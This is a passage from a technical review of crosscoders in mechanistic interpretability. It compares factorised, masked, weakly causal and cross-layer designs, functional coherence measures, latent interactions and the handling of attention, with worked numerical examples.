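The smaller code can't be the whole explanation, though. Demou and colleagues also trained a factorised crosscoder with the same number of latents, about the same number of weights and the same sparsity. It builds the encoder and decoder vectors for all layers from a shared set of factors, so a latent's weights at one layer are not independent of its weights at another. It matched or beat the SAEs' reconstruction error on three of the four models and had the highest F1 scores on all four. A single code of 64 active latents can evidently describe eight layers quite well, but the standard crosscoder didn't learn such a code. Demou and colleagues attribute this failure partly to latents whose activation depends on only about two layers, even when they write to all eight. Each result comes from a single training run.

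Another approach is to keep a separate dictionary for each layer and train the dictionaries to fit together. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) first train each layer's dictionary to predict the residual stream one layer later, with 64 active latents. They then reduce the number of active latents to 32 and retrain from the last layer backwards. They train the last dictionary to preserve the model's output. For each earlier layer, the encoder produces a sparse code, and the decoder turns it into a prediction of the next layer's activations. The next layer's encoder, already trained and now frozen, converts this prediction into another sparse code. The loss is the squared difference between that code and the one the same encoder computes from the next layer's real activations.

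In the example with three features, this method would still use 13 latents but should make it easier to see which latent continues which. It also lets a feature change in ways that a crosscoder latent can't. In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. They also found a latent for speech that split into separate latents for content and attribution.

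To measure these links, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder vector by the encoder vectors of the next layer, and calculated how much of the total absolute weight went to the five strongest successors. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 54.5% for their method, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders and 27.2% for TopK SAEs. They acknowledge that this measure overlaps with what they trained for, and one of their controls shows that a high share can mean little. When they trained an unrestricted matrix to map one sparse code directly to the next, the share rose to 76.6% on average over eight models, but predictions of the next layer's activations were no better than assuming that the residual stream stayed the same.

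The steering results are better evidence. Kaneko and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that every method changed the model's output distribution by the same amount, then measured the effect on sentiment and truthfulness. Sparse-to-sparse dictionaries did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. In a small test that did not include crosscoders, a language model judged that a latent and its strongest successor represented the same concept in 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs, compared with 48% of the pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output.

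Crosscoders did better against SAEs here than in the work of Demou and colleagues. They steered more effectively than standard SAEs on both tasks in all eight models, and replacing activations with crosscoder reconstructions disturbed the models' predictions less. Three of the models appear in both studies, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The studies used different measures, and a reconstruction can have a large squared error but still preserve what later layers use. A crosscoder's code also draws on several layers, which may give it information that an SAE for one layer lacks.

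Neither study repeats the 2024 sweep over dictionary sizes and compute budgets, so the factor of two in training compute still rests on one preliminary experiment. The case for removing duplicates has held up better. Barez and colleagues still describe it as how cross-layer crosscoders simplify circuit analysis, and the factorised crosscoders show that a much smaller shared code can be nearly as accurate as separate SAEs. The 2024 impression that crosscoder latents are about as good as SAE latents is less secure, because it now seems to depend on the training method and on what the latents are used for.

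## Whether a latent depends on all the layers it writes to

Decoder norms show which layers a latent writes to, but the encoder determines how much each layer affects its activation. A latent can write to eight layers even if only one of them has much effect on whether it fires. Demou and colleagues found that this is common in standard crosscoders, so a latent that writes to many layers doesn't necessarily combine information from them.

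### Norm coherence and functional coherence

To compare reading with writing, Demou and colleagues define a latent's coherence as the sum of its dependence on each layer, divided by its largest dependence on any one layer. With $L$ layers, coherence runs from 1, if everything rests on one layer, to $L$, if all layers matter equally. Norm coherence measures dependence by the decoder norms:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert}.$$

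Functional coherence measures it by intervention. One sets the activation vector of layer $\ell$ to zero, leaves the other layers alone, and computes the latent's activation again. If $f_i(x)$ is the normal activation and $f_i(x_{-\ell})$ the activation without layer $\ell$, then

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x_{-\ell})}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

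So $S_i^\ell$ is the average relative change, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The two can disagree widely. Suppose a latent covers four layers, has no bias, and fires at 2.0 on a typical token:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Contribution to the activation | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | |
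| Relative change if zeroed | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 1.1 |

By its decoder norms, the latent belongs to all four layers. In practice it is a detector for something at layer 2.

Demou and colleagues computed both measures for crosscoders trained on eight consecutive layers of Pythia-410M. Average norm coherence was above 7, close to the maximum of 8, but average functional coherence was only about 2.

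The high norm coherence may partly reflect how training starts. Demou and colleagues draw the initial decoder weights for every layer from the same random distribution, so before training each latent has nearly equal norms across layers and a norm coherence close to 8. Their crosscoders use BatchTopK, which lacks the penalty that sets weak decoder vectors to zero in an L1 crosscoder. A latent that seldom fires also gets few updates, so it could keep much of its initial pattern of norms.

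### Why latents might read so few layers

Demou and colleagues give two explanations. Nothing links the matrices for different layers, so a latent can shift its weight between layers without penalty as long as the reconstructions stay the same. The loss also doesn't depend on where an activation comes from, so a latent that relies on a single layer is as good as one that draws on all eight.

Both points are correct, but they show only that the loss doesn't favor any particular number of layers for a latent to read. They don't explain why latents end up reading about two layers rather than five or eight. Suppose two layers had identical activation vectors. The gradient for a layer's encoder vector is that layer's activation vector times a factor shared by all layers, so the two encoder vectors would get identical updates. If they started small, they would end up nearly equal, and the latent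 would read both layers.

The layers must therefore be unequal in some way. One possible reason is scale, since later layers have longer vectors, which contribute more to the activation when the encoder weights are equal. But if vector length grew steadily across eight layers and doubled in total, functional coherence would only fall from 8 to about 5.8. Many features may also be easier to read at one layer than at its neighbours, in which case relying on that layer is sensible.

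### Is zeroing a layer a fair test?

Functional coherence measures how the encoder divides its reading among the layers, which can differ from where the feature is present. With the two identical layers from before, a latent that gets 1.0 from each has a functional coherence of 2. If it got 2.0 from the earlier layer and nothing from the later one, its functional coherence would be 1, even though it would fire on the same tokens at the same strength and reconstruct both layers equally well.

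Real layers overlap a great deal, though they aren't identical. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) predicted the activations of later layers from earlier ones using affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which explained a large fraction of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. The Pythia layers were six apart. Demou and colleagues used eight consecutive layers of the same model, which probably overlap more, so a latent could read one of them and still describe all eight fairly well. Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders in which each latent reads only one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. These latents always have a functional coherence of 1, and Lindsey and colleagues consider such crosscoders promising for studying circuits.

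Zero is also a questionable replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model component, and lists alternatives such as the component's average activation. The choice can change the functional coherence. Suppose layer A contributes 3.0 to a latent on every token and 3.5 when a rare feature is present, layer B contributes 0 normally and 0.5 with the feature, and the bias is −3.0. With the feature present, the latent fires at 1.0. Zeroing layer A switches the latent off, while zeroing layer B halves its activation, so functional coherence is 1.5. If we replace each layer with its average, the activation falls by about half in both cases, and coherence is about 2. Zeroing exaggerates layer A's role because it also removes the constant contribution of 3.0, which is unrelated to the feature.

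Thresholds can cause the opposite error. Suppose a latent fires only if its total is above 1.5, and four layers contribute 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Removing any one of them switches the latent off, so it gets the maximum functional coherence of 4 even though one layer contributes most of the total.

The formula also has a weakness on tokens where the latent does not normally fire. If a layer suppresses the latent, zeroing that layer can make the latent fire, and the formula then divides the change by $\epsilon$, which Demou and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$. A single such token could outweigh all the others in their sample of 10 million and push the latent's coherence towards 1. Averaging only over tokens where the latent normally fires would avoid this.

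For these reasons, an average of 2 is good evidence that encoders rely heavily on a few layers, but weak evidence that the features exist at only a few. One could test the second claim by trying to predict a latent's activation from each layer alone. If the predictions were accurate at all eight layers, the latent would be tracking a cross-layer feature, even if its encoder relied on only a few of them.

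### Factorised and masked crosscoders

The factorised crosscoder from the comparison with SAEs is the unmasked version of a design that Demou and colleagues call the fmxcoder. It links the layers' weights by tensor-ring factorisation. The encoder has one weight for every combination of coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$. A standard crosscoder learns each weight separately, while an fmxcoder learns a matrix $A_j$ for each coordinate, a matrix $B_i$ for each latent and a matrix $C_\ell$ for each layer, and calculates

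$$W_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The decoder is built in the same way from its own matrices.

For Gemma 2 2B, these matrices are $12 \times 545$, $545 \times 32$ and $32 \times 12$. The only layer-specific part of the encoder is therefore a set of 384 numbers that all the latents share, whereas the encoder of a standard crosscoder has about 38 million separate weights for each layer. Each latent still has nearly as many parameters of its own, since $B_i$ has 17,440 entries and a latent in the standard encoder has 18,432 weights. The more important difference may be in training, because an update caused by one latent also changes the shared matrices, and so the weights of every other latent.

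The other change is random layer masking, which favors latents that read several layers. For each token, training sets each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, usually 0.05, and the crosscoder has to reconstruct all the original activations from the remaining inputs. Suppose a latent should contribute 1.0 to a reconstruction. If it reads only one layer, it contributes nothing when that layer is masked, so the average squared error is 0.05. If it reads eight layers equally, it usually loses only an eighth of its activation at a time, and the average squared error is about 0.008 (ignoring thresholds).

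The ablations on Pythia-410M test the two explanations for low functional coherence. Factorisation alone left coherence at about 2, so the separate matrices can't be the whole cause. Masking alone didn't raise it either, so penalising narrow dependence is not enough in a standard crosscoder. Using both raised it to about 4.

Demou and colleagues argue that masking in a standard crosscoder can adjust only the layers that a latent already uses. Strictly, whenever a latent fires, the gradient reaches its encoder weights for every unmasked layer. But if masking removes the layer that a latent relies on, the latent usually won't fire, so it gets no gradient on the tokens where reading another layer would help. In a factorised crosscoder, latents share matrices, so other latents can still change the silent latent's weights on those tokens. This would explain why masking works only with factorisation,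 although the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

### What higher coherence is worth

Masking makes latents redundant across layers by design, by setting layers to zero during training, and functional coherence measures this redundancy by setting a layer to zero. With $p = 0.05$ and eight layers, exactly one layer is missing for about 28% of training tokens, as in the test. A standard crosscoder is never trained on such inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a similar problem with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout makes zeroing a more accurate test, but it also encourages redundant computation, which can make the results less useful for interpretation. Part of the rise in coherence therefore results from the training method, so other measures are needed to judge whether the latents are better.

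The table compares fmxcoders with and without masking on classification and reconstruction. The F1 scores come from the single latent that best identifies each category. The last two columns count how many of the 16,384 latents GPT-4o-mini judged to represent a meaningful concept.

| Model | F1, unmasked | F1, masked | Error, unmasked | Error, masked | Concept latents, standard crosscoder | Concept latents, masked |
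|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 78.3 | 73.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 74.3 | 68.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.4 | 71.2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.9 | 73.0 | 2.03 | 2.07 | 405 | 3,319 |

Masking barely affects the reconstruction error, but it lowers the F1 score on every model. Factorisation accounts for all the improvement over standard crosscoders on both measures, but it doesn't raise functional coherence. In a wider sweep on Pythia-410M, stronger masking kept raising coherence and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. A simpler factorisation, which gives each layer, latent and coordinate a vector instead of a matrix, had similar benefits without masking. With masking, its F1 scores on three of the four models were barely above those of separate SAEs. The unmasked version is the better choice for finding latents that identify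 categories of text.

Demou and colleagues also report that fmxcoder latents separate members of a category from non-members by a much wider margin, measured as the distance between the latents' activations on the two groups. This margin is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations, which can vary because these crosscoders do not fix the length of the decoder vectors.

The judge's results are more favourable to masking. For Gemma 2 2B, the masked latents with the highest functional coherence included one for verbs of advocacy (7.1) and one for US states and cities (6.9), while latents with a coherence of 1.0 responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. However, the judge compared masked fmxcoders only with standard crosscoders, so some or all of the increase in concept latents could come from factorisation rather than masking. Counting concept latents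 in the unmasked fmxcoders too would help separate the two effects. The number of latents judged to represent surface patterns also rose on three of the four models, and Demou and colleagues warn that cheap judges are often poor at separating meaning from grammar.

The low scores of the standard crosscoders may also be partly due to how they were trained. Demou and colleagues trained every version with the same learning rate and no warm-up, and these settings may suit the factorised version better.

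### Latents that act together

Coherence concerns what makes a latent fire. Understanding what a latent does also requires knowing how the model's next layer responds to it, which can depend on which other latents are active. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this dependence using compact proofs. One can prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example, but that proof is as long as the computation. Someone who understood the model should be able to prove nearly as tight a bound in fewer steps, so the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound measure how well they understand it.

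A crosscoder trained on every layer suggests how to build such a proof. Let $T_\ell$ be the function that layer $\ell$ computes, and let $K_\ell$ be the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The error of the crosscoder's reconstruction at layer $\ell$ then satisfies

$$\lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell \rVert \le K_\ell \lVert a^{\ell-1} - \hat a^{\ell-1} \rVert + \lVert T_\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1}) - \hat a^\ell \rVert .$$

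The first term carries over the error from the previous layer. The second depends on whether the real layer would turn the crosscoder's reconstruction of its input into the crosscoder's reconstruction of its output. Checking this for every combination of latents would take far too long, so the proof treats the layer's output as a sum of separate effects, one for each latent, and counts the remainder as interaction.

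A small example shows why an MLP creates interactions between latents. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise, and two latents contribute 0.8 and 0.7. Neither latent alone activates the neuron, but together they produce an output of 0.5, so studying them separately would miss the neuron's response.

For each neuron and token, the study picks the dominant latent $i$, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input in absolute terms. It then measures the interaction of every other latent $j$ with it as

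$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_k^{\mathrm{out}} \rVert}{N}\, \bigl| f_j \, (w_k^{\mathrm{in}} \cdot W_{\mathrm{dec},j}) \bigr| ,$$

where $w_k^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_k^{\mathrm{out}}$ are the input and output vectors of neuron $k$, $W_{\mathrm{dec},j}$ is the latent's decoder vector just before the MLP, and $N$ adjusts for the layer's scale. In the example, the interaction would be 0.7 times the length of the neuron's output vector, divided by $N$.

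This measure is an upper bound, so it can be above zero even when two latents don't interact. For example, if a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and two latents contribute 2 and 1, the output of 3 is the sum of their separate effects, but the measure still counts the 1 as interaction. The study compared the measure with Shapley–Taylor indices, which isolate the part of an effect that two latents have only in combination but take far longer to compute. Ablations based on either measure gave similar results.

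The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 1,536 latents, of which about 20 were active per token. On average, the dominant latent supplied only 30% of the absolute input to a neuron. Keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved just 10% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction. This test is generous because the latent kept can differ from neuron to neuron.

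The study then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all non-dominant latents. With a moderate penalty, the dominant latents alone retained 63% of the recovered performance. A stronger penalty raised their share of the input to 80% but increased the reconstruction loss by about 20% and halved the performance that the full reconstruction recovered in the second layer.

The stronger penalty hardly changed how well a language model could describe when each latent fires. With the penalty, the descriptions correctly identified 88% of activating examples and 92% of non-activating ones, compared with 90% and 91% without it. A latent can therefore have an accurate description even if we can predict little about what the MLP will do from that latent alone. The usual way to interpret a dictionary is to label each latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, which does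 not test how well the latent alone predicts what the MLP will do.

Some computations may be impossible to describe in terms of single latents. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both. There, the penalty worked only until the dominant latent supplied about 60% of a neuron's input, after which the reconstruction loss rose steeply.

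It may be better to interpret latents that act together in groups. The study sorted the story model's latents into 73 clusters by how strongly they interacted. When GPT-4o was given descriptions of some of a cluster's members, it picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The measure so far covers only MLPs, and the resulting bounds for a whole model are still too loose to prove anything useful about its performance.

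## Acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal crosscoders

Latents in a standard crosscoder can read every layer, though on average they rely on only about two. Researchers can instead decide before training which layers each latent can read and reconstruct, and fix its encoder and decoder vectors for all other layers at zero. Lindsey and colleagues describe three variants.

- In an acausal crosscoder, every latent can read and reconstruct every layer.
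- In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones.
- In a strictly causal crosscoder, each latent predicts only what the model computes after the point that the latent reads. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The table shows these restrictions for one latent in a four-layer model. The latent belongs to layer 2, except in the acausal crosscoder. The digits in each group of four stand for layers 1 to 4, in order, with 1 for a vector that training can adjust and 0 for a vector that stays at zero. The residual stream at layer $\ell$ here means $h'_\ell$, the vector that enters that layer's MLP.

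| Dictionary | Reads residual stream | Reconstructs residual stream | Predicts MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Transcoder | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Acausal crosscoder | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Strictly causal crosscoder | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |

An SAE is a weakly causal crosscoder restricted to one layer, and a transcoder is a strictly causal crosscoder restricted in the same way. A weakly causal crosscoder for this four-layer model has one group of latents for each layer. The first group writes to all four layers, the second writes to three, and the last writes only to layer 4, so the last group is an ordinary SAE. The last group of a cross-layer transcoder also writes to only one layer, so it is an ordinary transcoder.

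Other papers define these terms differently. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reconstructs each layer only from that layer and earlier ones. This definition includes the weakly causal crosscoder but would also allow a latent to read several layers. They treat the cross-layer transcoder as a separate method. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses "causal" for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, and counts transcoders among their forerunners. Because usage varies, readers may want to check whether the latents of a "causal" crosscoder also have to reconstruct the layer they read.

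### The cost of reading only one layer

Lindsey and colleagues found that, at equal training compute, weakly causal crosscoders had slightly worse loss than per-layer SAEs and slightly better loss than acausal crosscoders. However, they needed dictionaries 3 to 4 times as large as those of acausal crosscoders to reach the same loss.

These two results are consistent because a weakly causal latent has fewer vectors to train. In an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors, 36 in all. A weakly causal latent has one encoder vector and, if the latents are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. An acausal latent therefore takes about 3.4 times as much compute to train, so a dictionary with three to four times as many weakly causal latents takes about as much compute as the acausal one.

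The lag in dictionary size probably comes from features that build up gradually. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.3 at layer 5 and 1.0 at layer 6. An acausal latent can detect it at layer 6, where the signal is clear, and reconstruct both layers. A weakly causal latent that reads layer 6 can't reconstruct layer 5, and one that reads layer 5 has only the weak signal to detect, so the dictionary may need both latents. The acausal latent avoids this by using a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one, which also makes it unsuitable as a step in a circuit.

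The compute figures come from a simple implementation that multiplies whole matrices, even though nearly all latents are inactive on any given token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes sparse kernels, routines that skip the inactive latents. Training an SAE takes six large matrix multiplications, because the encoder and the decoder each need one to compute their output and two to compute gradients. Sparse kernels shrink all of these except the one for the encoder's output, since the encoder has to calculate every latent's value to find out which are active. The theoretical reduction in compute is therefore up to sixfold.

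Sparse kernels could save far more compute for a weakly causal crosscoder than for an SAE, because most of the crosscoder's weights are in the decoder. With simple matrix multiplication, one of its latents in an 18-layer model takes about five times as much compute as an SAE latent (10.5 vectors against 2). If only the encoder's first multiplication remained, the two would take the same compute, since each has one encoder vector, and the crosscoder latent would also serve all later layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that sparse kernels might let weakly causal crosscoders beat per-layer SAEs on compute, but they did not test this. An acausal latent would still read 18 layers, so sparse kernels would help it no more than they help an SAE.

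### Why the cross-layer transcoder is strict

A cross-layer transcoder is strictly causal, even though a latent that reads layer $\ell$ also predicts an output of layer $\ell$. The latent reads the MLP's input, $h'_\ell$, and predicts the MLP's output, $m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$, so everything it predicts comes later in the computation than what it reads.

It matters that the target is the MLP's output and not the residual stream. The residual stream after the MLP is $h'_\ell + m_\ell$, which contains the vector that the latent has just read. The same goes for later layers. In the four-layer model,

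$$h'_4 = h'_2 + m_2 + \mathrm{Attn}_3 + m_3 + \mathrm{Attn}_4 .$$

A weakly causal latent can therefore reconstruct part of layer 4 by copying what it reads at layer 2. In a cross-layer transcoder, that latent's only targets are the MLP outputs $m_2$, $m_3$ and $m_4$, so copying its input helps only if the MLPs write something similar.

Suppose a feature for French text is in the residual stream from layer 1 onwards and no MLP responds to it. A weakly causal crosscoder needs a latent for this feature because it has to reconstruct the residual stream. A cross-layer transcoder doesn't need one, because its latents describe only what the MLPs do and leave out information that just passes through the residual stream.

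Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the full equations. If $f^k$ stands for the activations of the latents that read layer $k$, then

$$f^k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^k_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h'_k), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f^k .$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. In the second equation, the latents of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers contribute to the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$. If two MLPs jointly compute a feature, a single latent that reads from the earlier layer can account for both contributions.

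The sparsity penalty differs from the one in an L1 crosscoder. For each latent it is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\, f_i\big),$$

where $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert$ is the joint norm of the latent's decoder vectors and $c$ is a constant. Because it uses the joint norm, this penalty is unlikely to set weak decoder vectors to zero. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, which makes the penalty for a strongly active latent nearly constant. It then works almost like a count of active latents and puts little pressure on their activations to shrink.

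Cross-layer transcoders are expensive. With $L$ layers, a residual stream of $d$ dimensions and $ed$ latents per layer, Barez and colleagues count

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

weights, ignoring biases. This is $L$ encoder matrices plus $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, each with $ed^2$ entries. Going from 18 layers to 36 multiplies the total by 3.7. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, that corresponds to about 63 billion weights, more than twenty times as many as the model has. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, their estimate is about 3,844 hours.

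The obvious alternative to a cross-layer transcoder is a separate transcoder for each layer, which has as many encoder weights but only about $2/L$ as many decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about as well on others. They need far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra computation each latent requires. This comparison did not use sparse kernels, which could in principle cut the computation of a cross-layer transcoder by a factor of up to $L/2$. However, the usual way of training JumpReLU also sends gradients to inactive latents, which a sparse kernel would skip. Ameisen and colleagues think this may not matter, but they had not tried it. With sparse kernels, moving data between processors would also be more likely to become a bottleneck.

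They also suspect that linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, could provide much of the benefit without giving each latent its own decoder vector for every later layer. The factorised crosscoders of Demou and colleagues use a similar idea, and their shared weights also improved the latents.

### A crosscoder on either side of one MLP

A transcoder shows what makes its latents fire, but not whether the MLP has added something new. The direction it writes might already have been in the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues addressed this with a crosscoder that has two sources, the residual stream just before an MLP and the MLP's output. Its latents read only the first but have to reconstruct both:

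$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h' + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h' = W^{\mathrm{pre}}_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b^{\mathrm{pre}}_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \hat m = W^{\mathrm{post}}_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b^{\mathrm{post}}_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

In terms of the earlier table, this is an SAE and a transcoder for the same layer with a single encoder between them.

Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for the residual stream before the MLP and one for the MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the share of the two vectors' combined length that belongs to the MLP's output, and the latents fell into three clear groups. Latents with a share near 0 write only to the residual stream before the MLP, so they represent features that this MLP does not write. Latents with a share near 1 write only to the MLP's output, and Lindsey and colleagues describe them as newly computed. The latents in between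 write to both. The penalty may have made the groups look more distinct than they are, since penalizing the sum of norms tends to remove weak decoder vectors.

Because the encoder reads only the residual stream before the MLP, it is possible to work out which existing latents feed a new one. Before the ReLU, the value of a new latent $i$ is its encoder vector's dot product with $h'$, plus a bias. Replacing $h'$ with its reconstruction gives

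$$w_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot h' + b_i \;\approx\; \sum_j f_j \,\big(w_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot W^{\mathrm{pre}}_{\mathrm{dec},j}\big) + \text{constant}.$$

As with transcoders, each term in the sum is the contribution of one existing latent $j$. One can calculate the contributions for a single token or average them over a dataset.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which the new latent fires on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs are latents that each fire on one of these words in particular contexts. With made-up numbers, suppose the latent for "special" has an activation of 2.0 and a dot product of 0.5 with the new latent, the latent for "particular" has 1.5 and 0.6, and the constant is −0.4. The new latent then fires at 0.6 on "special" and at 0.5 on "particular". The new latent doesn't write to the residual stream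 before the MLP, which makes sense because the latents for the individual words already reconstruct that part. They often found a more abstract latent with specific instances as its inputs, but their evidence is anecdotal.

A simple linear classifier could have detected the words that activate the "newly computed" latent before the MLP acted, because the latent's activation is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h'$, cut off at zero. The MLP adds a separate direction for the general concept, which later layers can read without having to detect each word. One latent also can't represent a condition that no weighted sum can test. For instance, if an MLP responds when exactly one of two features is present, the dictionary needs at least two latents to describe it, one for each case.

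### Information that attention moves between tokens

All three kinds of crosscoder work on one token position at a time, but because of attention, a latent's activation may be caused by another token. Suppose attention in layer 3 brings information to the word "it" that the word refers to a cat. An acausal or weakly causal crosscoder can have a latent for this information at that position, but nothing at the same position in layer 2 explains where the information came from. A cross-layer transcoder leaves out even more, because it isn't trained to predict the outputs of attention. Its latents at layer 3 can read the information once it has arrived, but they will represent it only if an MLP uses it.

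Attention has two steps that need separate explanations. Each attention head first calculates a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into the attention pattern, whose weights $A_{t,s}$ determine how much position $t$ takes from each position $s$. It then multiplies the vector at $s$ by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, scales the result by $A_{t,s}$, and adds it at $t$. The second step is linear as long as the pattern doesn't change, but the first is not.

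Lindsey and colleagues propose three ways to deal with attention. The simplest is to record the attention patterns on a given prompt and treat them as fixed. Ignoring normalisation, an earlier latent $j$ at position $s$ then contributes

$$f_j \, A_{t,s}\, \big(w_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot W_{OV}\, W_{\mathrm{dec},j}\big)$$

to a later latent $i$ at position $t$ through one head. With an activation of 2.0, an attention weight of 0.5 and a final factor of 0.6, the contribution is 0.6. Had the head given that position a weight of only 0.1, it would have been 0.12. The method shows the effect of the weight but takes the weight itself as given.

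Ameisen and colleagues used this approach in their diagrams of how latents lead to an output, and they report many cases where it makes the diagrams essentially useless. In one prompt, the writer says that they loved visiting Aunt Sally and begins the next mention of her with "Aunt". Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The diagram traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is true but uninformative. In smaller models, certain attention heads attend to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". One would want an explanation of that match, which happens when the attention pattern is calculated.

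The diagram for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It attributes the answer "B" to latents on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate this by hand. They found three latents that seem to fire on the correct option in such questions, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. Their account of how attention uses these latents is still partly conjecture.

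Explaining an attention pattern is harder than tracing the information that moves through it, because each attention score depends on two vectors. Before normalisation, the score is $h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s$, where $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If both vectors are sums of latents' contributions, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. With a hundred active latents at each position, this sum has 10,000 terms per head for each pair of tokens.

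Another of the three proposals is to combine a strictly causal crosscoder for the MLP outputs with a weakly causal one for the attention outputs. The weakly causal crosscoder would describe the information that attention brings to each position and merge repeats of it in later layers. But it would read the attention output at the position where the information arrives, so it would not identify where the information came from or why it was moved.

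The most ambitious proposal is to replace attention layers with versions that people can interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces one such replacement, Lorsa, which uses thousands of heads to imitate an attention layer. Only a few of these heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. One reason for this design is that the original heads may not be the right units, since several can carry out one function together. In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE latents, and they were better suited to finding circuits, especially for features that several original heads compute together.

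The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs, so that both parts of a layer have a sparse replacement. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides diagrams made with this combination for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. These diagrams show a transfer between tokens as a separate node, rather than leaving it implicit in an arrow as the diagrams of Ameisen and colleagues do.

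## Why a latent that reads later layers cannot be a step in a circuit

An arrow from latent $j$ to latent $i$ in a circuit diagram represents a causal effect. Changing $j$'s activation should change $i$'s through computations that the network performs in a normal run. The network computes its layers in a fixed order, so within one run nothing in layer 3 can affect layer 2.

The latents of an acausal crosscoder don't fit into the order in which the network computes its layers. Each latent adds up contributions from every layer, so it has no value until the network has computed the last layer, yet it also writes to the first. In an 18-layer model, latents $i$ and $j$ both read from and write to all 18 layers, so there is as much reason to draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ as from $j$ to $i$.

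For the same reason, an acausal crosscoder can't provide a replacement model, which is a copy of the network where a dictionary's reconstructions replace some of the original parts. The copy would have to reconstruct layer 1 before computing layer 18. But reconstructing layer 1 requires the latents' activations, which depend on layer 18.

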